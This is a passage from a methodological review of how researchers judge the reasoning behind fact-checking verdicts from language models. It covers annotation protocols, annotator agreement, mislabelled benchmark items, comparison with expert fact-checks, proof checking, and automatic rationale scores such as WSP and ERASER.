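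The count of 428 is less certain and probably too low, because the students had less reason to look for flaws when the verdict was right. They may have missed some even when the verdict was wrong. At 73% accuracy, 5,940 verdicts would have been wrong, but the students found flaws in only 4,463 of the explanations for them. An explanation that leads to a wrong verdict should contain a flaw, unless the gold label is wrong. So either accuracy on these claims was nearer 80%, or the students missed up to a quarter of these flawed explanations.

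They also had little evidence to check the explanations against. The gold evidence averaged 64 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim, while the flawed explanations averaged 208, so the models must have made many statements that the evidence didn't cover. If two students read every explanation, each read about 4,400 in six weeks, or nearly 150 per working day.

The 8.8% in CANDY is far below the 50% that guessing between two equally common labels would produce. Most of the flaws may have pushed the verdict the wrong way, such as by inventing support for a false claim. The students may also have flagged fewer flaws in explanations whose verdicts were right. The published counts are not detailed enough to separate these two effects, so 2.7% is best read as a rough minimum for these models when they work from memory.

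### Sound reasoning that a benchmark marks wrong

CANDY treats the gold labels as correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had people read rationales partly to check whether the gold labels were right. They took 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including all eleven they found in LLM-AggreFact. Each item consists of a document and a statement to check against it.

Four large models gave a verdict and a rationale for every item. On about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the gold label. LLM judges then screened the rationales for completeness, coherence and soundness, and Seo and colleagues kept the 344 items that passed all three checks. The human annotators therefore saw only the most persuasive arguments against the benchmark's labels.

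Five of the paper's authors read the model's reasoning, two to each item, and spent about four minutes per item. They answered two questions: whether the reasoning was correct, and whether anything about it was debatable. If both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the gold label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted a model error. They counted the remaining items as ambiguous.

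The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of items, so the team reviewed the disagreements in a second round. According to the main text, the team reviewed 106 items where the readers disagreed about the reasoning but neither saw anything debatable, and 65 more where they disagreed only about whether something was debatable. According to the appendix, however, the team revised 65 of the 106. The final counts depend on this second round, but the paper gives no agreement figure for it.

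| Final category | Items | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label wrong | 117 | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% |

A benchmark that scores only labels would count all 344 disputed verdicts as failures, although only 68 (20%) were clear model errors. In most of these, the model had missed a detail of the statement or misread the evidence. The 20% figure does not apply to disagreements in general, because the LLM judges had already removed the weaker rationales. Seo and colleagues also caution that their overall figure of 16% ambiguous or mislabelled items does not apply to the original datasets, which they had filtered and rebalanced.

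A system also gets credit when its verdict matches a wrong gold label, even though its rationale is probably bad. The screening could not catch such a case if all four models agreed with the label, because people never read those items.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items to make a new test set, ClearFacts. They put the 159 ambiguous items, with their original labels, into a second set, GrayFacts. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, for six of the nine models they ranked.

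| Model | Before correction (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for verification, fell from second to fifth, and three larger general models each rose one place. Part of this change may come from how Seo and colleagues selected items. They corrected a label only if one of four large general models had given a different verdict, so the corrections favour the way such models judge a document. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models may reason in much the same way.

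The selection also helps explain the very low scores on GrayFacts, where o1 did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had contradicted its label, and similar models would tend to contradict it too. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets' different conventions for labeling ambiguous cases are another cause.

### Why people disagree about reasons

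Many of the disagreements in Seo and colleagues' study were about how much a reader may infer beyond what the document states. In 38% of the ambiguous items the document was incomplete or indirect, and in 30% the wording had more than one reasonable reading. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. One statement followed from a news article only if the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A model made that connection and accepted the statement, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have called the same rationale unsupported.

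Rationales can also be partly right. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), a study of long-document tasks, graded each answer separately from its reasoning. Most disagreements about the reasoning concerned borderline cases, such as a sound start with a missing step or an unsupported shortcut to a correct answer. Annotators may agree on what is missing but disagree on whether the omission makes the rationale wrong.

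Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave annotators multiple-choice questions and a model's reasoning with the final answer removed. In a set of 72 annotations, kappa was 0.70 for which answer the reasoning led to, 0.53 for whether it contained enough information, and 0.39 for whether it was logically coherent. Annotators could pick the answer from a short list but had to decide for themselves what counted as coherent.

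*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found a larger gap, using school maths word problems in eleven languages instead of fact-checking. Claude Sonnet 5 graded twelve models' solutions and checked them for "compositional collapse", Beesetty's term for a failure in which a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers and two other models judged 179 of the solutions. They agreed closely with Claude on whether the answer was right (kappas from 0.854 to 0.932), but much less on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse (0.049 to 0.348).

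The native speakers' kappa on collapse was 0.093. They gave the same label as Claude on 50.7% of the 142 solutions they had judged wrong, which sounds like moderate agreement. But Claude found collapse in 66% of these solutions and the speakers found it in 37%, so chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

Each of these low figures compares a rater with the same LLM grader, Claude, so they don't show that people disagree with each other about the kind of failure. Beesetty had a second group of native speakers rate the 142 solutions, and the two groups agreed at 0.659 on the 121 that received a definite label from both. Claude had worked from different instructions, with a broader definition and no example. When Beesetty gave it the human instructions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147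 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where both gave a definite label, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the instructions.

Some of it came from faulty test items. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems omitted the statement that certain puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Claude found collapse in 27 of the 32 affected solutions, while the two groups of native speakers found it in 4 and 8. As with Seo and colleagues' mislabelled items, a grader who trusted the reference answer would have counted the model's correct reading of the text as an error.

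In Beesetty's study, half of the failed maths solutions showed signs of more than one kind of failure, and a program assigned each to the first category that matched. Changing the order of the tests moved the share of failures classed as collapse from 26% to 76%. The CANDY students also followed a decision tree and gave each flawed explanation one category, so the order of the questions may have affected the breakdown of the 428 flawed explanations, though not the total.

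### Designing an annotation protocol

Hiding the verdict from annotators is a good way to test whether a rationale supports it. Annotators infer a verdict from the rationale, and the researcher compares it with the system's, as Ovalle and colleagues did with multiple-choice answers. This keeps annotators from excusing a weak argument because its conclusion is right. But the method doesn't test whether the rationale is true. A reader of "Work on the Tarn Bridge began only in 1936" would infer "refuted", which matches the system's verdict, although the date is a misreading. Annotators therefore need a second step, in which they see the evidence and check each statement against it.

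Annotators can also be swayed by information other than the verdict. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a study of question answering, had one annotator label 50 outputs without seeing how a model had graded them. Ten had deliberately corrupted rationales that the model had accepted as supporting the answer, and the annotator accepted one of these. *RW-Post* (2025), a benchmark for fact-checking posts that combine text and images, hid which system had written each rationale and shuffled the order. Its three annotators also scored the benchmark's own reference rationales, without knowing which they were, and gave them 0.94 to 1.00 out of 1. This suggests that the annotators weren't finding fault indiscriminately. In *Beyond Verdicts*, one author did the human checks alone and knew which model had written what.

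Annotators should see both the text that the system used and the gold evidence. An annotator who sees only the gold evidence may mark a true statement as invented because the system found it elsewhere. It also helps to record the passage behind each judgment. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled claims from chatbot answers and saved the passage they relied on. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims from the saved passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. Checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50. The CANDY students received $300 each, or about 14 cents per explanation, but they did not have to search for evidence.

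An "unclear" option keeps annotators from guessing, but researchers need to report how they counted it. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, the two human readings agreed at a kappa of 0.77 with "unclear" included and 0.87 without it. In Beesetty's study, the second group of native speakers marked 21 of the 142 solutions "unclear". Counting all of these as "no" gave a kappa of 0.650 between the two groups, and counting them as "yes" gave 0.467. The first group had a similar option and never used it, so how the form presents the option may matter.

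Two people should label each rationale independently, and the researchers should report their agreement before any discussion. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on 52.4% before discussion, and the settled counts alone would make the categories look much clearer than they were. Raw agreement can be misleading when flaws are rare. If two annotators each mark three of 100 rationales as wrong and have only one in common, they agree on 96% of the rationales, but kappa is only 0.31.

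The sample must include correct verdicts, because the wrong-reason rate is the share of them that have flawed rationales. Seo and colleagues' 344 items cannot give that rate, since the team chose them for their disagreement with the gold label. Including wrong verdicts too keeps annotators from assuming every verdict is right, and shows how often they catch flaws that are likely to be there. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLM judges, people read 130 of the judges' rationales in each language, about half of them for wrong verdicts. With such a mix, researchers have to calculate the rate of flawed rationales separately for correct and wrong verdicts, because a system's real output is rarely half wrong.

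If the wrong-reason rate is as low as the estimate for CANDY, the sample must also be large. Among 300 randomly chosen correct verdicts, a rate of 2.7% would yield about eight wrong rationales, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.2%.

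## Comparison with expert fact-checkers' reasoning

Annotators who grade a rationale have to decide what a good one contains. When an expert has already reviewed the same claim, researchers can compare the model's reasoning with the expert's. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou did this in *Beyond Verdicts* for 84 false health claims that each misuse a real study. When the two differed, the researchers also tested whether the model's reasoning was sound, since a model may find a valid objection that the expert didn't mention.

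### False claims that cite real studies

In *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) drew 184 such claims from reviews by Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. They treat each claim as the conclusion of an argument that starts from an actual finding of the study. Other details of the study expose gaps in the argument, and each gap needs a false assumption to bridge it. Annotators wrote out these assumptions and labelled each with one of nine fallacies.

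For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 goes back to a 2005 study in which chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus.

| What the study did | False assumption | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Used cells in a laboratory | What works in cells works in people | Composition |
| Used SARS-CoV-1 | The virus behind COVID-19 responds in the same way | False equivalence |
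| Used chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect | False equivalence |

*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) linked these summaries to passages in the studies. The resulting dataset, MissciPlus, has 114 claims, and its 84 test claims are the ones used in *Beyond Verdicts*.

The fallacy labels are fairly subjective. When at least two Missci annotators found the same gap, their agreement on its label was 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. Many gaps fit more than one label. For example, a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair relied on a study of the virus's spike protein. The claim's error could be ambiguity (not distinguishing the viral protein from the vaccine's) or false equivalence (assuming that the two behave alike). The "fallacy of exclusion" (ignoring relevant evidence) could apply to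 almost any gap. It was the most common label even though annotators had instructions to prefer a more specific one.

Models can also find the right problem but mislabel it. In a human evaluation of GPT-4's output for Missci, about 87% of the assumptions it wrote with the better prompt bridged the gap, but only 50% also had a fitting label.

### From explanation to graph

Ghafoor and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They compared reasoning as follows:

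1. A model reads the claim and the full study, gives a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", and explains it in three to ten sentences. It does this three times per claim, and the researchers keep one explanation that came with the verdict "incorrect", if there is one.
2. GPT-5 turns the explanation into a graph by copying out the sentences that describe the study, its findings, and each premise for why the claim doesn't follow. It gives each premise one of the nine fallacy labels. It does the same for the relevant part of the expert's review, which one of the researchers had picked out by hand.
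3. The graph is split into sub-graphs, each with one fallacy, its premise, and the study context and findings behind it.
4. A model's sub-graph matches one of the expert's if both have the same fallacy label and their texts are similar enough. The three tested models act as judges and score similarity from 0 to 5. A majority score of at least 3 is enough, with the median used if all three differ.
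5. Unmatched sub-graphs go through a grounding test. GPT-5 writes five questions about each part and answers them twice, once from the part itself and once from the study. One researcher compares the answers.
6. The three judges then score each grounded sub-graph from 0 to 2 for relevance to the claim and sufficiency for the verdict "incorrect". It needs a 2 on both.

A sub-graph counts as accepted if it matches the expert's or passes both tests.

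In the paper's hydroxychloroquine example, the expert's explanation produced one sub-graph, labelled "hasty generalisation" (drawing a conclusion from too small a sample). The model's explanation produced a matching sub-graph and a second one, labelled "fallacy of exclusion". The second had no match in the expert's explanation, so it went on to the tests. For instance, if its premise had been that the researchers used only laboratory cells, GPT-5 might have generated a question about what they tested the drug on, and the answer would have been the same from the premise as from the study. The second sub-graph passed all the tests, so Ghafoor and colleagues accepted it as a valid alternative path to the verdict.

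Neither label appears in Missci's hydroxychloroquine example. The two papers may be discussing different claims, but the same objection can easily get different labels. Science Feedback's *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness* explains in one sentence that a cell-culture test on a different virus cannot show that a drug will cure COVID-19 in a living person. GPT-5 could represent this as one sub-graph or two, and could plausibly label it composition, false equivalence or hasty generalisation. If it made different choices for the expert's reasoning and the model's, the two would not match even though they made the same point.

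### How often models reasoned like the experts

The table combines the published results for explanations based on the full study. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" verdicts, average of three runs | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| **Claims with expert-matched reasoning, of all 84** | 27 (32.1%) | 13 (15.5%) | 7 (8.3%) |
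| **Sub-graphs** | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Matched the expert's | 30 (19.0%) | 13 (10.2%) | 10 (11.9%) |
| Unmatched but accepted | 99 (62.7%) | 89 (70.1%) | 63 (75.0%) |
| Rejected as not grounded | 10 (6.3%) | 11 (8.7%) | 5 (6.0%) |
| Rejected as insufficient or irrelevant | 19 (12.0%) | 14 (11.0%) | 6 (7.1%) |
| **All accepted sub-graphs** | 129 (81.6%) | 102 (80.3%) | 73 (86.9%) |

The 32.1%, 15.5% and 8.3% are shares of all 84 claims, including those that the model failed to call "incorrect". Dividing instead by the average number of "incorrect" verdicts gives about 43% for GPT-5, 21% for Qwen3-32B and 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B figures are slightly too high, because a claim was included if any one of the three runs called it "incorrect". Claude's 8.3% is therefore low mostly because it called fewer claims "incorrect". When it rejected a claim, its reasoning matched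 the expert's about as often as Qwen3-32B's did.

Most of the reasoning that differed from the expert's passed the tests. Of the unmatched sub-graphs, 77% passed for GPT-5, 78% for Qwen3-32B and 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. This is plausible, because a flawed claim often has several independent flaws. Science Feedback's *Claim that hydroxychloroquine-azithromycin improves COVID-19 recovery is unsupported at this stage* criticises a study of 80 patients for having no control group, enrolling mostly low-risk patients, and not publishing data on individual patients. A model could reject the claim for any one of these reasons. Expert reviews are also not exhaustive, and Missci annotators who worked from the same review found, on average, 72.5% of the gaps in the final combined list.

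The match rate also depends on the task. For MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the relevant passages, told it to name the fallacies, and counted its best five answers. It identified at least one annotated fallacy in 44% to 50% of claims, depending on the prompt. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, but to match the expert in *Beyond Verdicts*, it had to reject the claim and then happen to raise the same objection.

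The wrong-reason rate can differ from the share of rejected sub-graphs, 13% to 20%, because an explanation can contain several sub-graphs. Claude Opus 4.7's 84 sub-graphs came from about 37 explanations. If its 11 rejected sub-graphs were each in a different explanation, about 30% of the explanations would contain a faulty argument. But an explanation with a weak argument and a sound one may still justify its verdict, so the wrong-reason rate could be much lower. Of the 65 rejected sub-graphs across the three models, 39 were grounded in the study but mostly too weak to justify the verdict.

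### Verdicts without the study

Ghafoor and colleagues also asked the models for verdicts without giving them any evidence. All three models called more claims "incorrect" than they did after reading the full study.

| Model | "Incorrect", no study | "Incorrect", full study | "Correct", no study | "Correct", full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 4.8% | 23.8% |
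| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 12.7% | 38.6% |

The full-study figures are for a detailed prompt that told the models to look for distortion and exaggeration. With a shorter prompt, the models called only 20% to 40% of the claims "incorrect". The models had probably learned from training that many of the claims were false, and the studies then misled some of them, because each study contains a real finding that resembles the claim. Part of the difference may arise because the detailed prompt asks whether the claim represents the study faithfully, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.

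Earlier models showed the same pattern. Glockner and colleagues found that GPT-4 called 3.6% of the MissciPlus claims true when asked without evidence and 27.4% when given the relevant passages. In the same study, smaller models trained for scientific fact-checking accepted 37% to 56% of the claims. Their other verdicts counted as correct rejections, but the models did not seem to detect what was wrong with the claims. Passages that exposed a gap shifted their verdicts towards "not enough information", much as unrelated passages did.

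Every claim tested in *Beyond Verdicts* is false, so a system that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. Testing true claims as well would reveal this. When Glockner and colleagues added 100 true health claims, Llama 2, without evidence, called all the false claims false, but also 69.3% of the true ones. GPT-4 called 68.3% of the false claims false and only 6.7% of the true ones, so it was using real knowledge.

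The lack of true claims also makes the accepted reasoning harder to interpret. In a preliminary experiment by Glockner and colleagues, models asked to find fallacies reported them in 85% to 99% of the false claims and 78% to 99% of true ones. A model that finds fault with almost any claim will produce some good objections to false ones. *Beyond Verdicts* cannot show how many objections to true claims would have passed the same tests.

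### How reliable the acceptance rates are

The grounding test depended heavily on one person's judgement. At first, 96 of the 316 unmatched sub-graphs failed it. The researcher who had compared the answers then re-checked the failures, knowing which model had written each, and reversed 70 of them. Qwen3-32B benefited most, with 40 of its 51 failures reversed. The paper's explanation is that many of GPT-5's questions were too generic or asked for a different level of detail from the study's, which is believable. But re-checking only the failures could raise the acceptance rate and not lower it. If every reversal was a mistake, the rates would still be at least 70% for GPT-5 and 74% for Claude Opus 4.7, but could be as low as 49% for Qwen3-32B. According to the paper's limitations section, the re-check raised the share of grounded sub-graphs by 5 to 19 percentage points, but its results table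 shows increases of 12 to 31.5.

The sufficiency test was probably lenient. The judges were the same three models whose reasoning was being tested, and they were told that the final verdict was "incorrect" and to assume that the sub-graph's contents were valid. A judge given the conclusion in advance may overlook a missing step, as a human annotator may.

GPT-5 was instructed to ignore tangential sentences when building the graphs and to drop any premise that didn't clearly fit one of the nine fallacies. This would have removed most irrelevant reasoning before the relevance test, in which 286 of the 290 grounded sub-graphs received full marks. Ghafoor and colleagues did compare GPT-5's graphs with a person's and report strong agreement, but only for explanations that GPT-5 itself had written.

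In the matching step, requiring the same fallacy label probably misses some real agreement with the expert. The similarity threshold may also accept some false matches, because two texts can score 3 even if they take different positions on the same point.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 84 claims, the 95% interval for expert-matched reasoning is about 23% to 43% for GPT-5, 9% to 25% for Qwen3-32B and 4% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5's lead is therefore fairly convincing, but the order of the other two is not.

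GPT-5 may also have seen the expert reviews in training, since they are public. However, its expert-match rate was higher on ten newer claims (64.7%) than on the main set, whereas memorisation would have made it lower. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that ten claims are too few to settle the question.

### Checking the logic with a proof checker

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, replaced the judges' view of sufficiency with a formal check. They tested 15 models, counting versions with and without extended thinking separately, on 107 climate statements from the LOGIC-Climate dataset. The models had to name the fallacy in each statement, so a correct label means that a model agreed with the human annotators about the fallacy, not that it gave a correct verdict on a claim.

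Each model named up to three fallacies per statement and explained each choice. The system translated each explanation into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If Lean rejected the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair it up to four times, with instructions not to add new logical content.

A model might call the statement "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalisation because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean version assumes that the evidence is vague, that the claim lacks specificity, and that the claim draws a broad conclusion. It also assumes a rule that anything meeting those conditions is a faulty generalisation. Lean confirms that the label follows from these assumptions, but it does not check whether the evidence really is vague or whether the rule is a good definition.

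For most models, over 90% of predictions passed the proof check, but only about 20% matched the human labels. Huang and colleagues report that correct labels with failed proofs generally made up less than 2% of all predictions, and conclude that correct labels rarely come with unverified reasoning. Two models slightly exceeded 2%. As a share of correct labels, the failures ranged from 0% to 11% across models. Adding up the published results for all 15 models gives 33 failures among 770 correct labels, or 4%.

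Predictions that named a different fallacy from the annotators' also failed only 4% of the time (about 122 of 2,768). A pass therefore gives almost no information about whether the label agrees with the human one. Some mismatches may be the annotators' mistakes, since the dataset labels a plain statement about where a man works as an "intentional fallacy". But if nearly everything passes, the low failure rate among correct labels is not evidence that the reasoning behind them was especially good.

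Repairs may have made the check easier to pass. Only 37% of the translations compiled at first, but 91% did after one repair and nearly 99% after four. Most of the early failures were probably coding errors, but a repair can also, despite the instructions, fill in a logical step that the explanation lacked.

A check of this kind can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the stated premises, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a false premise, an invented rule or a translation that changes the meaning. In the Tarn Bridge example, the misreading that work began only in 1936 would pass when combined with the rule that a bridge cannot open before work on it starts. The fact that work began in 1926 is true but insufficient, so it would fail on its own, but it would pass if the model added a rule that every bridge takes at least five years to build.

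## Automatic scores for rationales

Besides checking proofs, researchers can score rationales automatically by comparing the cited text with the claim, removing parts of a rationale to see how much they matter, or having a language model grade each step. These methods are practical to run on thousands of rationales, and the claim that 50% to 69% of small models' correct answers rest on flawed reasoning comes from one of them.

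### Whether the cited text supports the claim

The Warranted Supports Proportion, or WSP, is the share of a system's "supports" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim. Dey and Collomosse introduced it in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), where a "warrant" is the text that a system cites for its verdict:

WSP = "supports" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim / all "supports" verdicts

DeBERTa, an entailment model, checks whether the text entails the claim. A "supports" verdict without a usable citation still counts in the denominator, so it lowers the score.

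Dey and Collomosse tested three small open models on four datasets. For FEVER and SciFact, they supplied only the gold sentence for each claim, so the models had no irrelevant documents to cite. For 5PILS and DP, they supplied a pool of retrieved documents. The table shows verdict accuracy followed by WSP, both in percent, for models that gave a verdict and a quotation in a single step.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
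|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 / 68.7 | 69.7 / 48.1 | 71.8 / 50.2 | 57.9 / 45.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7 / 47.8 | 67.6 / 29.9 | 76.4 / 34.9 | 67.4 / 29.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7 / 49.7 | 76.1 / 40.0 | 74.8 / 44.8 | 61.9 / 37.2 |

On DP, Llama3.1-8B had the highest accuracy (67.4%) and the lowest WSP (29.7%). Ranking the models by WSP instead of accuracy reverses their order on both DP and 5PILS. On FEVER, Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-9B were almost equally accurate, but their WSP differed by 19 points.

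Dey and Collomosse sort the failures into five types. The invented examples below use the claim "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1932."

| Type | What is wrong with the cited text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It is about a different person, thing or event | A railway bridge upstream opened to traffic in May 1932 |
| Predicate | It is about the right thing but a different property, action, quantity or time | Workers finished painting the Tarn Bridge in May 1932 |
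| Aggregation | Separate passages cover parts of the claim but do not describe one event | One page is about traffic on the Tarn Bridge, another about a bridge that opened in May 1932 |
| Undercutter | It supports the claim on its own, but missing context defeats it | A newspaper reported the opening in May 1932 and corrected the date a week later |
| Unable | It is missing, garbled or impossible to find in the evidence | The quotation appears in none of the documents |

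WSP cannot detect an undercutter, because the cited text does entail the claim.

### A repair and its cost in accuracy

Dey and Collomosse's fix, SIFT, makes a model reach its verdict in stages. The model splits the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, where they apply, and copies a passage for each part. The first verdict depends on how well these passages cover the parts. The model then looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and revises the verdict if the passage conflicts with it.

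The last stage matters because the separate parts lose their context. Without it, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.7% in a single step to 61.1%. With it, accuracy recovered only to 78.7%, while WSP rose from 49.7% to 59.3%. Both changes were larger for Llama3.1-8B on DP, where WSP rose from 29.7% to 68.1% and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 53.8%. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, SIFT raised WSP in eleven and lowered accuracy in eight.

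Dey and Collomosse argue, probably rightly, that part of the lost accuracy came from correct verdicts that rested on inadequate text, but they acknowledge that SIFT also misses claims the evidence does support. A system can raise its WSP by answering "supports" less often. If it answered "supports" for only one claim and quoted the perfect sentence for it, it would score 100%, so Dey and Collomosse recommend reporting WSP together with accuracy.

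Much of the loss seems to come from the fixed list of questions. When Dey and Collomosse instead had the models split each claim into as many single facts as it contained, accuracy was higher than SIFT's in eight of the twelve combinations and WSP was higher in nine. Gemma2-9B reached 93.3% accuracy and 68.1% WSP on FEVER, better than its single-step results on both measures. They kept the fixed questions because a further checking layer they had designed depends on them.

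That layer can overrule SIFT's verdict using scores from DeBERTa, the same model that calculates WSP. It raised Qwen3-4B's WSP on 5PILS by 22 points. With a different entailment model, MiniCheck, as the scorer, the gain was 15.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore remains when the scorer changes, but some of it may come from fitting the system to the model that evaluates it.

### From WSP to a wrong-reason rate

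Gemma2-9B's WSP of 49.7% on FEVER does not show that half of its correct verdicts had bad reasons. WSP covers only "supports" verdicts, so it leaves out claims that a system refutes. Its denominator also includes wrong "supports" verdicts, which a wrong-reason rate should exclude. The entailment model also often fails to recognise valid support.

Dey and Collomosse measured how often this happens by comparing the entailment model's decisions with the gold labels. On FEVER, it accepted the cited text for 61.6% of the "supports" verdicts that matched the gold label (the hit rate) and for 8.1% of those that did not (the false-alarm rate). If *p* is the true share of well-supported verdicts, then

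WSP = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

*p* = (WSP − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For Gemma2-9B on FEVER,

*p* = (0.497 − 0.081) / (0.616 − 0.081) ≈ 0.78

The correction lowers the estimated share of unsupported verdicts from about 50% to 22%. The 22% is a rough estimate, because the two rates used in the correction come from gold sentences and pool the results of three models. Applying the same rates to Qwen3-4B, whose WSP was 68.7%, gives a supported share of 113%, which is impossible, so the hit rate must differ between models. Qwen3-4B's quotations were evidently easier to confirm than average. Those of the other two models were therefore probably harder to confirm, and Gemma2-9B's true share of supported verdicts may be above 78%.

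Since the models had only the gold sentence to cite, Dey and Collomosse counted a "supports" verdict as well supported whenever the gold label was "supports". By that definition, every correct verdict has good support, and the remaining 22% are wrong verdicts rather than right verdicts with wrong reasons. A WSP of 49.7% on FEVER is thus compatible with no wrong reasons at all. Some of the entailment model's rejections may still be justified, because a model can quote too little of a good sentence. SIFT's quotations had a hit rate of 83.2% on FEVER, so the choice of words to quote does seem to matter.

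The gap seems more likely to be real when models have to choose among retrieved documents. 5PILS and DP have no gold sentences, so Dey and Collomosse had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge a sample of Qwen3-4B's "supports" verdicts without seeing the WSP scores. The sample combined verdicts from the single-step set-up, SIFT and the checking layer. Gemini's estimates of the well-supported share were 48.6% on 5PILS and 45.0% on DP, with margins of error of at least 12 points. Across all four datasets, it agreed with the entailment model on 86% of the sample. The well-supported shares include wrong verdicts, and no person checked Gemini's judgements. Dey and Collomosse describe WSP as a conservative lower bound on good support, but Gemini's estimates were below some of the WSP values, so the bound may not hold outside clean evidence.

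### Removing parts of a rationale

A cited passage can entail a claim even if the model ignored it. One way to test for this is to delete the passage and observe the model's confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two standard measures. In their benchmark, a rationale is a selection of words or sentences from the input. If *m*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its verdict given the whole input *x*, and *r* is the rationale, then

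comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the model stays about as confident when given only the rationale. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the Tarn Bridge claim is false. Its confidence drops to 60% without the sentence about May 1932, and to 93% with only that sentence. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.02.

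DeYoung and colleagues compared several methods of picking out the words that mattered to one model on FEVER, so the verdicts were the same for every method. Words chosen by the model's attention weights, which some researchers had used as explanations, had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random words. Words chosen by LIME, which measures how a model's output changes when its input is altered, reached 0.212.

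They also tested models that select words first and base the verdict only on that selection. One scored 0.718 (macro F1) on FEVER although it selected none of the evidence that people had marked. A version trained on the human-marked evidence selected some of it but scored almost the same, 0.719. The first model may have relied on cues in the wording of the claims.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reviews a standard objection to these measures, which is that deleting words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may drop because the text is unfamiliar, even if the deleted words didn't matter.

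Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, applied deletion to rationales that language models write themselves. Large models labelled claims "real" or "fake" and explained each verdict, typically in more than ten verification steps. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then read each rationale with and without a given step. The contribution of step *l* is

Δ*ₗ* = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps except *l*)

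where P is the small model's confidence in the verdict. A positive value means that the step made the small model more confident. In rationales with correct verdicts, an average of 42.85% of steps had a negative contribution, and most steps had a contribution close to zero. Wang, Miao and colleagues conclude that many rationales with correct verdicts contain useless or even harmful steps.

The figure for rationales with wrong verdicts was almost the same, at 41.55%, so the share of negative steps barely distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. A step can lower the small model's confidence because it considers evidence for the other side, which a careful fact-check should do. If two steps make the same point, removing either one changes little, so both will look unnecessary even though the argument needs one of them. The small model did not write the rationales, so its confidence shows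 how much a step influences a different model, which may differ from what led the original model to its verdict.

To measure sufficiency, Wang, Miao and colleagues ranked the steps by contribution and looked for the smallest number, κ, that preserved the small model's confidence. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of rationales with correct verdicts, and four or fewer in about 12.9%. The published condition is

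log P(verdict | claim, best κ steps) ≥ 0.99 × log P(verdict | claim, all steps)

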